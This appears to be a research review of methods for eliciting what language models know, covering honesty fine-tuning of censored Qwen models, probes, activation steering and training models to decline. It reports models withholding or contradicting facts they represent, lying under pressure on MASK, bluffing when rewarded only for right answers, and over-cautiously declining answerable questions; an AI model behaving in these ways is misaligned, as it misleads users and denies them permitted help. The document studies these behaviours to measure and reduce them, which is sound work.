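The study reports results for single answers, which are what a user sees, and for ten answers pooled, which an auditor could easily collect. Pooling helps most when the answers differ. If each answer had an independent 14% chance of including a fact, at least one of ten answers would include it 78% of the time. The 8B model mentioned 14% of the facts in a single answer but only 26% over ten, so it probably tends to omit or contradict the same facts each time.

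### Training on unrelated subjects

Casademunt and colleagues tried nine sets of honesty data. For both models, the set that worked best on the development questions consists of conversations in which the user asks whether the assistant's previous reply was fully honest and unbiased. In one, the assistant is a language coach instructed to maximise test scores and keep this secret. It declines to help a student game an English exam, then correctly states that this reply was honest. In other conversations, the first reply is deceptive and the assistant admits it. Because some of the first replies are honest, the model can't learn simply to confess every time.

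None of the honesty data covers the censored subjects. Qwen3-32B also wrote the replies in the chosen set, so the training can't have passed on facts from an uncensored Western model. The researchers trained each model on up to 5,000 conversations, adjusting only a small low-rank correction to its weights.

They compared this training with an instruction to be honest, with steering, and with few-shot prompting that used 16 earlier questions the model had answered truthfully. They also had the models complete plain text without a chat template. The table shows the share of reference facts mentioned in one answer and across ten answers, and the share of single answers that contradict at least one fact.

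| Method | 32B: one answer | 32B: ten answers | 32B: answers with a falsehood | 8B: one answer | 8B: ten answers | 8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 69% | 37% | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| Instruction to be honest | 57% | 76% | 35% | 17% | 27% | 36% |
| Steering | 62% | 85% | 25% | 23% | 40% | 46% |
| Few-shot prompting | 72% | 86% | 21% | 34% | 50% | 48% |
| No chat template | 54% | 85% | 17% | 29% | 61% | 29% |
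| Honesty fine-tuning | 55% | 77% | 33% | 52% | 73% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for reference | 82% | 98% | 4% | 82% | 98% | 4% |

Honesty fine-tuning raised the 8B model's pooled result from 26% to 73%, well above any other method. In the 32B model, it did about as well as telling the model to be honest and worse than the other three methods. If GPT-4.1 mini's pooled result is the maximum, fine-tuning recovered about 65% of the missing facts in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one. These shares are probably too low, because the reference facts came from GPT-4.1 mini's answers and the Qwen models may never have learned some of them.

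The fall in falsehoods is less impressive, because in both models the difference between the untrained and honesty-trained versions is small enough to be sampling error. But this comparison understates the 8B model's improvement, since its complete refusals also fell from 18% of answers to 1%. Among the answers that were not refusals, the share with a falsehood fell from about 55% to 37%. The instruction to be honest seems to have made the 8B model's answers more truthful overall, but it doubled refusals to 35%, and the share of the remaining answers with a falsehood was still about 56%.

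Letting the models think before answering hardly helped. The 32B model mentioned 48% of the facts with thinking and 45% without, and the 8B model mentioned 13% with and 14% without. On obscure trivia, thinking recovers a large share of the facts that models store but can't directly recall. The small effect here suggests that these models were mostly withholding the facts, although they might also use the thinking to prepare a censored answer.

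All of these scores come from AI graders. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examined political censorship in nine open-weight models and found that AI judges reported evasion two to three times as often as human raters. The grader here had a narrower task, checking each answer against a single fact, and the same grader scored every method, so the comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute scores.

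### Honesty learned or censorship worn away

Almost any fine-tuning might have weakened the censorship. As a control, Casademunt and colleagues trained the models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers that Stanford researchers released in 2023. Training on Alpaca, which was not designed to teach honesty, also made the models' answers more truthful, but training on the honesty data improved them more.

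If any kind of training weakened the censorship, the content of the answers shouldn't matter much. To test this, the researchers kept Alpaca's questions and had DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, write new answers. Training on this version lowered honesty scores, though probably not by much, since the paper elsewhere describes the result as similar to the baseline. So the number of training steps alone can't explain Alpaca's effect.

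The researchers suggest that Alpaca's original answers, which an OpenAI model wrote, may have moved the Qwen models towards non-Chinese values. It's also possible that DeepSeek's answers changed the weights less, because they resemble what a modern Qwen model would write anyway, while Alpaca's short, plain answers are much less like Qwen's own. In that case wear could still explain the difference, because the Alpaca answers would have caused more of it.

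The comparison between Alpaca and the honesty data is also weaker than it looks, because it uses the same ten development questions that the researchers used to choose the best of nine honesty sets. The best of nine will usually look better than a single control even if all ten datasets are equally good. The researchers also tuned the training settings for the winning set. Results on the 90 test questions confirm that honesty training works, but they don't show how much better it works than training on ordinary chat data.

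Few-shot prompting raises the same doubt. Filling the prompt with random chat replies also made the 32B model considerably more honest, and the researchers attribute most of the method's effect to filling the context rather than to the truthful examples. A model may be less likely to censor itself late in a long conversation.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides direct evidence that training on harmless data can undo earlier restrictions. It reports that one pass through Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, made three Llama and Qwen models substantially more willing to answer harmful requests. However, the learning rate was five times the one Casademunt and colleagues chose for honesty training, so the training may have weakened the restrictions more.

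Frank tried to remove political censorship without training, by deleting a direction associated with political sensitivity from the activations of four models, one of them a Microsoft model included for comparison. Three then gave accurate answers. The fourth invented historical events in 72% of its answers, apparently because its factual knowledge was entangled with the censorship. Removing suppression can therefore be enough to bring out the facts, but not in every model.

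Casademunt and colleagues tested an intervention that only stops a model from refusing. In the 8B model, it almost eliminated refusals but did not reduce the share of answers with a falsehood, and the model mentioned only 24% of the facts in a single answer, compared with 52% after honesty training. Honesty training must therefore have done more to the 8B model than stop it from refusing. In the 32B model, the intervention against refusals did slightly better than honesty training, so those results give no reason to think that honesty training did more than stop refusals.

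Frank's results also show why researchers shouldn't use refusals to measure censorship. Across three generations of one model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while answers became as slanted towards the Chinese government's account as his scale allowed. A researcher who counted only refusals would have wrongly concluded that censorship had decreased.

Whether training added honesty or removed suppression matters for predicting what the training will do elsewhere, though not for someone who only wants the facts about Tiananmen. Removing suppression can help only where earlier training added it, while a general tendency to be honest should also help where a model misleads for some other reason. To separate the two, researchers could train a second model on similar conversations with a follow-up question unrelated to honesty. They could also check whether the honesty-trained model has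 become more willing to answer dangerous requests. If it has, the training more likely wore away suppression than added honesty.

### Recognising their own false answers

The censored models are much better at judging false answers than at avoiding them. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked it whether the answers were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In a second version, they asked the model directly whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements. They repeated both tests with honesty-trained models as judges. They left out ambiguous answers, which makes the task easier.

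The table's first figure for each model is the share of false answers the method flagged, and the second is the share of true answers it wrongly flagged. Balanced accuracy combines the two.

| Method | 32B: false / true answers flagged | 32B: balanced accuracy | 8B: false / true answers flagged | 8B: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 90% / 6% | 92% | 99% / 7% | 96% |
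| Judging the answer as another model's | 81% / 8% | 86% | 96% / 29% | 83% |
| The same, after honesty training | 84% / 25% | 80% | 94% / 23% | 86% |
| Confessing | 78% / 27% | 75% | 21% / 52% | 34% |
| The same, after honesty training | 77% / 55% | 61% | 76% / 50% | 63% |
| Linear probe | 86% / 43% | 71% | 69% / 3% | 83% |

Without any honesty training, the 32B model came within six points of the uncensored judge. This is further evidence that the model knows many of its answers are false. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the question also covers bias and evasion, and a model could recognise official phrasing without knowing what really happened.

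Both models judged answers less accurately when they had to confess. The 8B model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones. Other tuned models also rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it is presented as their own, so some of this difference may have little to do with censorship.

Honesty training brought little improvement. The 8B model's gain of about three points in judging answers is well within the margin of error, while the 32B model got worse because it flagged three times as many true answers. Training made the 8B model confess to far more of its false answers, but it still confessed to half of the true ones. The 32B model confessed to no more lies than before and made twice as many false confessions.

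The researchers trained the probes on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to Chinese politics. Each pair contains the same statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe nearly matched the 8B model's own judgment but did much worse than the 32B model's. Even the better result warrants caution, because both models' probes had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.61 in validation tests on common misconceptions and on answers to the development questions. The probe results also come from the models before honesty training, so they don't show whether that training made the truth easier to read from the activations.

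Better probes may work much better on the same kind of model. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant contradicts something it should know from the conversation. Some of the probes combine information from several layers and many tokens. On the same 90 censorship questions, almost every type of probe did better on larger models, and most had an AUROC above 0.90 on the largest ones. The weak result for the 32B model may therefore reflect a simple probe and a small training set more than a weak internal signal.

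### Larger models and remaining falsehoods

Casademunt and colleagues also tested three much larger Chinese models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Models from some other Chinese families, including GLM and Kimi, already answered most of the questions honestly. The table shows honesty scores out of 100, with the percentage of answers containing a falsehood in brackets.

| Model | No method | No chat template | Few-shot prompting |
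|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15 (38%) | 83 (6%) | 77 (13%) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 27 (44%) | 77 (11%) | 75 (18%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 (44%) | 76 (14%) | 51 (31%) |

These models evidently knew most of what they withheld, and changing the format was enough to bring it out. No method removed every falsehood from any model. GPT-4.1 mini itself contradicted a reference fact in 4% of its answers, so zero isn't a realistic target, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to that level. The researchers did not fine-tune any of the three models because of their size, so it is unclear whether honesty data would help them as much as it helped the 8B model or as little as it helped the 32B one.

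## How far interventions at inference time close the gap

If a probe can read the correct answer from a model's activations, shifting those activations in the right direction during inference might get the model to state that answer. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known such method, ITI, in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They tested it mainly on LLaMA-7B, one of Meta's first open models, so their results are dated, but later methods still build on the idea.

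### Shifting selected attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of each layer that copy information from one token position to another. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them, and ITI changes only those whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones. It works in five steps:

1. Pair the questions in TruthfulQA with prepared true and false answers, run each pair through the model, and record every head's output at the last token.
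2. Train a separate linear probe on each head and test it on pairs left out of the training. Many heads do no better than chance, but the best probe is 83.3% accurate.
3. Choose the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in the main experiment.
4. For each chosen head, find the direction θ from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. Scale θ to length 1 and measure σ, the standard deviation of the outputs along it.
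5. As the model writes its answer, add a shift along θ to each chosen head's output at every token.

The update for a chosen head is

new output = old output + α · σ · θ

where α sets the strength. Real heads output 128 numbers, but suppose one outputs only two, (0.2, −0.5), with θ = (0.6, 0.8), σ = 0.1 and α = 15. The shift is 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2), so the new output is (1.1, 0.7). Its position along θ has moved from −0.28 to 1.22. The layer then combines this output with those of the other heads as usual.

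The table compares ITI with other methods on LLaMA-7B, each using 5% of the questions as examples. The combined score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

| Method | Truthful | Combined score | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning on truthful answers | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
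| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Few-shot prompting with ITI | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's written answers. ITI raised the share of truthful answers by 17.5 points, so it closed less than half of the gap. This comparison is rough because the two accuracies aren't on the same scale.

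Some of the improvement came because the model replied "I have no comment" more often as α increased, and TruthfulQA counts that reply as truthful. The share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truthful share, fell from about 97% to 89%. Beyond a certain α, the combined score fell. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed in this test, so ITI had little effect on how the model ranked the prepared answers.

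ITI had a larger effect on two assistants that other researchers had built from LLaMA-7B. With more questions available for fitting, it raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna. However, the share of Vicuna's answers that were uninformative rose from about 7% to 16%.

The choice of heads matters a great deal. *REAL* (2025) describes a different way of choosing them, which raised the truthfulness of ITI's answers on Llama 2 7B Chat from 55% to 78% and their informativeness from 6% to 28%, as scored by a newer AI judge. That judge may be stricter than the one Li and colleagues used, but answers that are informative only 28% of the time are still of little use to anyone who wants the facts.

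### Contrasting prompts and contrasting layers

ITI needs answers that someone has labelled true or false. Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, can instead obtain a direction from two prompts. Researchers run the same input once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, and average the difference in activations over many inputs:

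v = average(h under the honest prompt − h under the dishonest prompt)

Researchers can then add αv to the activations at one or more layers while the model answers. The method doesn't require anyone to know the facts, but v may partly represent the tone of the prompt or a tendency to follow instructions.

Decoding that contrasts layers doesn't need a truth direction at all. In DoLa, a method by Chuang and colleagues, the software calculates token probabilities from an earlier layer as well as the last one, and favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two:

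score = log(probability at the last layer) − log(probability at the earlier layer)

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is". An early layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.50 and "Canberra" 0.10, and the last layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. Ordinary decoding picks Sydney. The method instead scores each token by how much its probability rises between the two layers, so it picks Canberra, which scores log(0.40/0.10) = 1.39, while Sydney scores log(0.45/0.50) = −0.11. This relies on the assumption that later layers add factual knowledge to earlier predictions based on common word patterns. To avoid promoting nonsense, the method considers only tokens to which the last layer already gives a fairly high probability.

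This assumption didn't hold well in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025), which compared DoLa with ordinary decoding on six benchmarks where probes were more accurate than the models' answers. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, DoLa lowered accuracy on five of the six.

### Copying the probe's verdict into the answer

Park and colleagues' own method, KAPPA, uses two probes. A knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and a prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Each probe has one direction per option, and together these directions define a subspace, a small part of the space of possible activations. KAPPA makes the smallest change to the activations that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe. Leaving out the constants, the update is

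h′ = h + P(PᵀP)⁻¹(Kᵀh − Pᵀh)

The columns of K are the knowledge probe's directions, and the columns of P are the prediction probe's. For example, suppose the prediction probe scores options A and B at 2 and 1, while the knowledge probe scores them at 0.5 and 2.5. If the two prediction directions are perpendicular and have length 1, KAPPA moves the activations by −1.5 along A's direction and +1.5 along B's, which makes the model more likely to choose B.

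In the table, KAPPA acts on six layers, and ordinary steering adds the average difference between two sets of activations.

| Method | Llama, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Llama, age bias | Qwen, age bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 58.8% | 59.9% | 83.2% |
| DoLa | 55.6% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 82.9% |
| Ordinary steering | 62.3% | 61.1% | 65.8% | 84.3% |
| KAPPA | 73.5% | 64.1% | 76.8% | 85.5% |
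| Knowledge probe | 76.3% | 80.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |

On TruthfulQA, KAPPA closed 86% of the gap in Llama but only 25% in Qwen, although Qwen's probe was more accurate. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much of the gap an intervention will close.

KAPPA also computes a separate shift for each question, using the output of a probe trained on correct answers. If the probe has learned something about the benchmark, KAPPA passes it on to the model. In the bias tests, for instance, the correct answer to about half of the questions is that the text doesn't give the answer. Llama chose this option in 13–27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38–51%. The probes may have partly learned how often that option is correct, which isn't knowledge the model had but failed to state.

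Probes and interventions added little on ordinary knowledge tests. On four of the five tests that Park and colleagues used, the probe's accuracy was within a point of the model's own. KAPPA also had little effect on free-form answers, raising Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% and lowering it on school maths problems from 91.6% to 90.7%. On the maths problems, letting Qwen write out its own answer helped far more than reading its activations. In multiple-choice form, Qwen solved only 47.8% of them, and the knowledge probe reached 50.3%.

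### Honesty under pressure

Unlike TruthfulQA scores, the MASK benchmark can show whether steering makes a model report what it believes, because it compares the model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. For each of the 1,500 examples, Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and add two indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no answer. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the fact, so none of its statements about that fact can count as a lie.

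A judge model extracts the claim from each statement made under pressure, and a program compares it with the belief. On 150 examples that people labelled by hand, this procedure agreed with the labels 86.4% of the time. The score is

honesty = 1 − share of examples on which the model lies

The score is the percentage of answers that aren't lies, so evasions raise it as much as honest statements do. Suppose a model gives 40 lies, 35 honest statements and 25 evasions on 100 examples, for a score of 60%. If steering turns 20 of the lies into evasions, the score rises to 80%, but the model still makes only 35 honest statements. This matters because evasion was common among models from early 2025. Their lie rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, yet none of them stated its belief in more than 46% of cases.

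Ren and colleagues tested two ways to raise the score of Llama 2 models. Adding an instruction to be honest raised it by 12.2 points for the 7B model and 8.8 for the 13B model. Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) raised it by 6.6 points for the 7B model and 13.1 for the 13B model. LoRRA combines steering and fine-tuning by training a small correction to the weights, so that the model's activations change as if a vector like v had been added to them.

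Later tests show that much depends on which layers researchers steer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) compared steering a single layer with steering many layers, most strongly in the middle and more weakly towards both ends. The table gives MASK honesty scores for three of the seven models tested.

| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread across layers |
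|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Spreading the vector gave the best result in six of the seven models, with Mistral as the exception. The researchers chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported results for the whole benchmark, which may exaggerate the improvements slightly.

The largest gain comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They fitted an honesty direction on 50 scenarios in which a model either admits or hides a failure of its own. Their method then changes only the tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a cut-off:

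h′ = h + (s − p)v if p < m, and otherwise h′ = h

Here v has length 1, p is the token's position along v, m is the cut-off, and s is a typical position for honest answers. With m = 0 and s = 3, a token at −2 moves to 3, while a token at 1 stays where it is.

This raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%, but it reduced the model's general abilities because the activations for many neutral tokens fell near or below the cut-off. A gentler version, which shifts each token in proportion to its distance from the cut-off, reached 75.5% and preserved abilities better. The same direction helped an automated investigator discover behaviours that other models had been trained to hide. It succeeded in about 80–90% of cases, compared with about 40% for an earlier honesty-steering tool. Some of the improvement on MASK may come from evasive answers, but the investigator could succeed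 only by identifying the hidden behaviour.

Some newer models score well on MASK without any intervention. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested 12 models that can process images on the public version and found high scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Both were still about average at winning a game in which some players must deceive the others. A high MASK score may therefore be weak evidence of honesty in other settings, although 12 models are too few to establish this.

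### Other tasks and answers that were already right

A truth direction is most useful if it also works on questions unlike those used to find it. Li and colleagues' TruthfulQA directions passed a modest test of this, raising LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into Google, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. In all three cases, the model only had to choose between prepared answers.

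Newer evidence is less encouraging. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, separated directions that detect truth in only one domain from a general direction that detects it in many. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured

advantage = log(probability of the right answer) − log(probability of a wrong one)

Directions for single domains raised the advantage by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 1.05. The general direction lowered the advantage by 0.07. Steering rarely corrected mistakes, because it had almost no effect where the model already preferred the wrong answer. The largest improvements occurred where the model was already most confident of the right answer.

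The wrong answers in this test were randomly chosen answers to other questions of the same type, such as another person's name. The model preferred the right answer in about 90% of cases before steering, which left few errors to correct. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, steering has more errors to correct.

Steering can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that ITI can do this because it applies the same strength to every answer, and proposes a method that checks the answer as the model writes it and leaves correct text alone. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested steering models to rely more on a supplied document than on what they learned in training. This worked when the document contained updated facts, and it did little harm when there was no document. But when the document was irrelevant or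 misleading, every steering method lowered accuracy.

The easiest way to see whether steering recovers facts or only makes a model more cautious is to sort the model's errors before steering it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) asked three models 4,000 factual questions and sampled several answers to each. They then steered the models towards "unknown", a direction based on the difference between questions the models could and couldn't answer. The table shows the increase in "I don't know" replies, in percentage points.

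| Original answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and seldom repeated across samples | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong, and usually repeated | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering mostly removed errors the models were already unsure about. It removed almost no confident errors, and it also removed some correct answers. Each model had only 33 to 71 questions where its main answer was wrong but at least one sample was right. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these in the three models, while a random push with the same side effects corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The result shows that honesty scores can rise without the model recovering any knowledge, although an "unknown" direction isn't designed to recover facts.

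### What success and failure show

When a fixed vector makes a model answer correctly in its own words, the answer almost certainly came from the model, not the vector. ITI adds the same vector whether the question is about medieval scholars or vaccines, so the vector can't contain both answers. But it can encode a general attitude, such as doubt about popular beliefs, and that alone could improve scores on TruthfulQA.

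Successful steering is less informative when the model only has to label statements as true or false. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along truth vectors switched the label in almost every case for all models except Qwen. But it switched labels in both directions, so the same steering that corrects a wrong "False" also makes the model label false statements as true. This is good evidence that the direction affects the label, but it is no evidence that steering makes the label more accurate.

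Comparisons with random directions strengthen the causal evidence. In Li and colleagues' tests, steering LLaMA-7B along a random direction raised its combined score only from 30.5% to 31.2%, while steering along the difference between averages raised it to 42.3%. The model's output must therefore be sensitive to something specific in that direction. Even so, a model could respond to a strong artificial push along a direction it hardly uses on its own.

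Failure is even harder to interpret, because the direction that best detects truth may be a poor one for steering. Suppose true and false statements differ in two numbers. The first differs by 2 on average but varies widely within each group (a variance of 4), and the second differs by only 0.5 but varies little (a variance of 0.05). If the two numbers vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by its variance:

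w = (2/4, 0.5/0.05) = (0.5, 10)

The difference between the averages is (2, 0.5), and its cosine similarity to w is only 0.29. Pushing along w mostly changes the second number, so it does little to make the activations for a false statement resemble those for a true one.

Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern in real models. They tested a series of directions between the two extremes, adjusting the steering strength so that each had the same side effects on unrelated text. The best truthfulness probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96, but steering with them had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the difference between averages. Li and colleagues saw the same thing in 2023, when steering with the probe's own direction gave a combined score of only 34.8%.

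A failed attempt to elicit knowledge isn't evidence that a model lacks it. Steering at one layer made the two Qwen models less honest on MASK, and steering across many layers made them more honest, although their knowledge was the same in both cases. Someone who tried only the single layer might have concluded that the models had nothing more to report.

A successful transfer also doesn't prove that a direction hasn't moved. Herbster and colleagues took their honesty direction from the original Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to a copy that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. This raised the copy's MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%, and they conclude that the training had not rotated the direction. But a partly rotated direction keeps some of its effect, and applying it strongly enough could make up for the rest.

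### Steering and fine-tuning on the same models

Neither steering nor fine-tuning is consistently better. Steering did worse than honesty fine-tuning in Anthropic's test on 32 dishonest models. In the censored Qwen models, it did somewhat better than fine-tuning on the larger model and much worse on the smaller one. Herbster and colleagues attribute earlier weak results for steering largely to poor training data for the steering direction and a poor choice of layer.

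On LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning on truthful answers produced almost as many truthful answers as ITI, but about 77% of its answers were informative, compared with 89% for ITI. Góral and colleagues found that steering and LoRRA both raised the honesty of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MASK, and that steering across many layers raised it more.

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compares steering with a training-free edit to the weights. Researchers ordered Llama 3.1 8B to lie about 100 questions not used to design the edit. The model made clear false claims in 68.4% of cases. An instruction to be honest reduced this to 55.7%, the best of 15 steering settings to 32.4%, and removing selected weights to 8.3%. The edit also raised correct answers from 32% to 92%, so the model was stating facts and not just avoiding the question. Since it had been lying on request,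 these facts were easy to reach. In a related test, selecting the weights using falsehoods presented as fiction reduced lying even more than selecting them using orders to lie. The edit may therefore remove a general ability to produce falsehoods on request, including harmless ones.

Steering also overlaps with changing the weights. ITI adds a constant vector at each layer, so developers can store that vector in the model's bias terms, which are part of its weights. LoRRA trains the weights to reproduce the effect of steering. If steering and fine-tuning correct the same failure, combining them should work only slightly better than using either alone.

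Góral and colleagues call steering and LoRRA complementary, but they report results only for each method alone. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and each method alone corrects 40. Using both would still correct only 40 if they succeed on the same lies, but 64 if their successes are independent, because the second method would correct 40% of the remaining 60.

The closest evidence comes from LLaMA-7B, where ITI raised the combined score by 13 points on its own but by only 2 when the prompt already contained worked examples, so most of its benefit overlapped with theirs. ITI's large gains on Alpaca and Vicuna show that it can add to ordinary assistant training, but neither model had been trained specifically for honesty. A direct test would compare the original and honesty-trained models, each with and without steering, and refit the steering direction after honesty training.

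## What rewarding "I don't know" does to stated knowledge

Steering a model towards "unknown" mostly removes wrong answers it was unsure about, but also removes some correct ones. Training a model to say "I don't know" involves the same tradeoff, and how often the model should decline depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to 1. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

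p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering improves the expected score. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The table shows this scoring for three questions.

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.6 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
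| 0.4 | 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 | "I don't know" |

A model that answers all three questions can expect 1.9 right answers and 1.1 wrong ones. If it answers only the first, it can expect 0.9 right and 0.1 wrong. Abstaining on the other two avoids one error on average but also gives up one right answer, including a 60% chance of being right on the second question. That may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for pop trivia, and in both cases what the model represents is unchanged.

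### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep making things up, since developers choose models and training methods partly by their test scores. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

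Accuracy alone can therefore hide a large difference in honesty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, answered 75% incorrectly and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, answered 26% incorrectly and declined 52%. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but it made almost three times as many errors.

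Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then measured what four frontier models from 2025 lose by being more cautious. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. The three outcomes in the table are calculated from the reported accuracy and a second score that subtracts a point for each error.

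| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

Errors fell much more than right answers did in every model, but between about a fifth and a third of the answers the check removed were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

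### Training on examples of declining

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) describe an early method in *Alignment for Honesty*. They took 8,000 trivia questions, sampled several answers to each from a Llama 2 chat model, and counted how many were right. If the share of right answers to a question reached a cut-off, they trained the model to answer it correctly. Otherwise, they trained it to apologise and decline.

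In one example, the model names Gimli as the dwarf in *The Lord of the Rings* in three of ten samples. With a cut-off above 0.3, it would learn to decline this question, even though it can produce the right name. A second version uses all ten samples but replaces the seven wrong ones with apologies. A third trains the model to say that it isn't completely sure, but that the dwarf is Gimli.

They measured the results with two scores. Prudence is the share of questions that the trained model declines, out of those that the original model didn't get right and the trained model still doesn't. Over-conservativeness is the share that the trained model declines out of those that the original got right. The overall honesty score is

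honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

A model that declines every question scores 0.5, as does one that never declines, so neither extreme earns a high score. Yang and colleagues report that training clearly raised this score and did little harm to the models' helpfulness.

But the score treats a question as unknown whenever the original model fails to answer it correctly. The Volvo question would count as unknown for Gemma, so training it to decline would raise its prudence, even though a probe ranks the right company first. The method can thus replace a wrong answer with a refusal even when the model represents the right answer. The refusal is more honest, but it doesn't make the latent knowledge easier to elicit. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) tries to choose training examples using the model's internal beliefs instead, because training to abstain can make a model too cautious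 or not cautious enough.

Training a model to decline some questions can also make it decline questions of a different kind. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of R-Tuning, another method that trains on "I don't know" examples. They labelled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so one correct answer was enough to avoid the label. After training on factual questions, the model declined 91.3% of a set of school maths problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83% before the training. Refusals don't explain the whole drop, since ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers to the same factual questions produced a model that almost never declined but solved only 16.3% of the maths problems.

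### Scoring right, wrong and declined separately

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold for answering at a 0.5 chance of being right. For each question, the model generates a group of answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

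Suppose a group contains one right answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers, with rewards of 1, 0, −1 and −1. The average is −0.25, so training favours the right answer strongly and "I don't know" slightly, and discourages the wrong answers. If declining also earned −1, as it would under a reward that only separates right answers from everything else, training would not favour it over a wrong answer. Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to bluff under a similar incentive.

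The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, with no documents supplied.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
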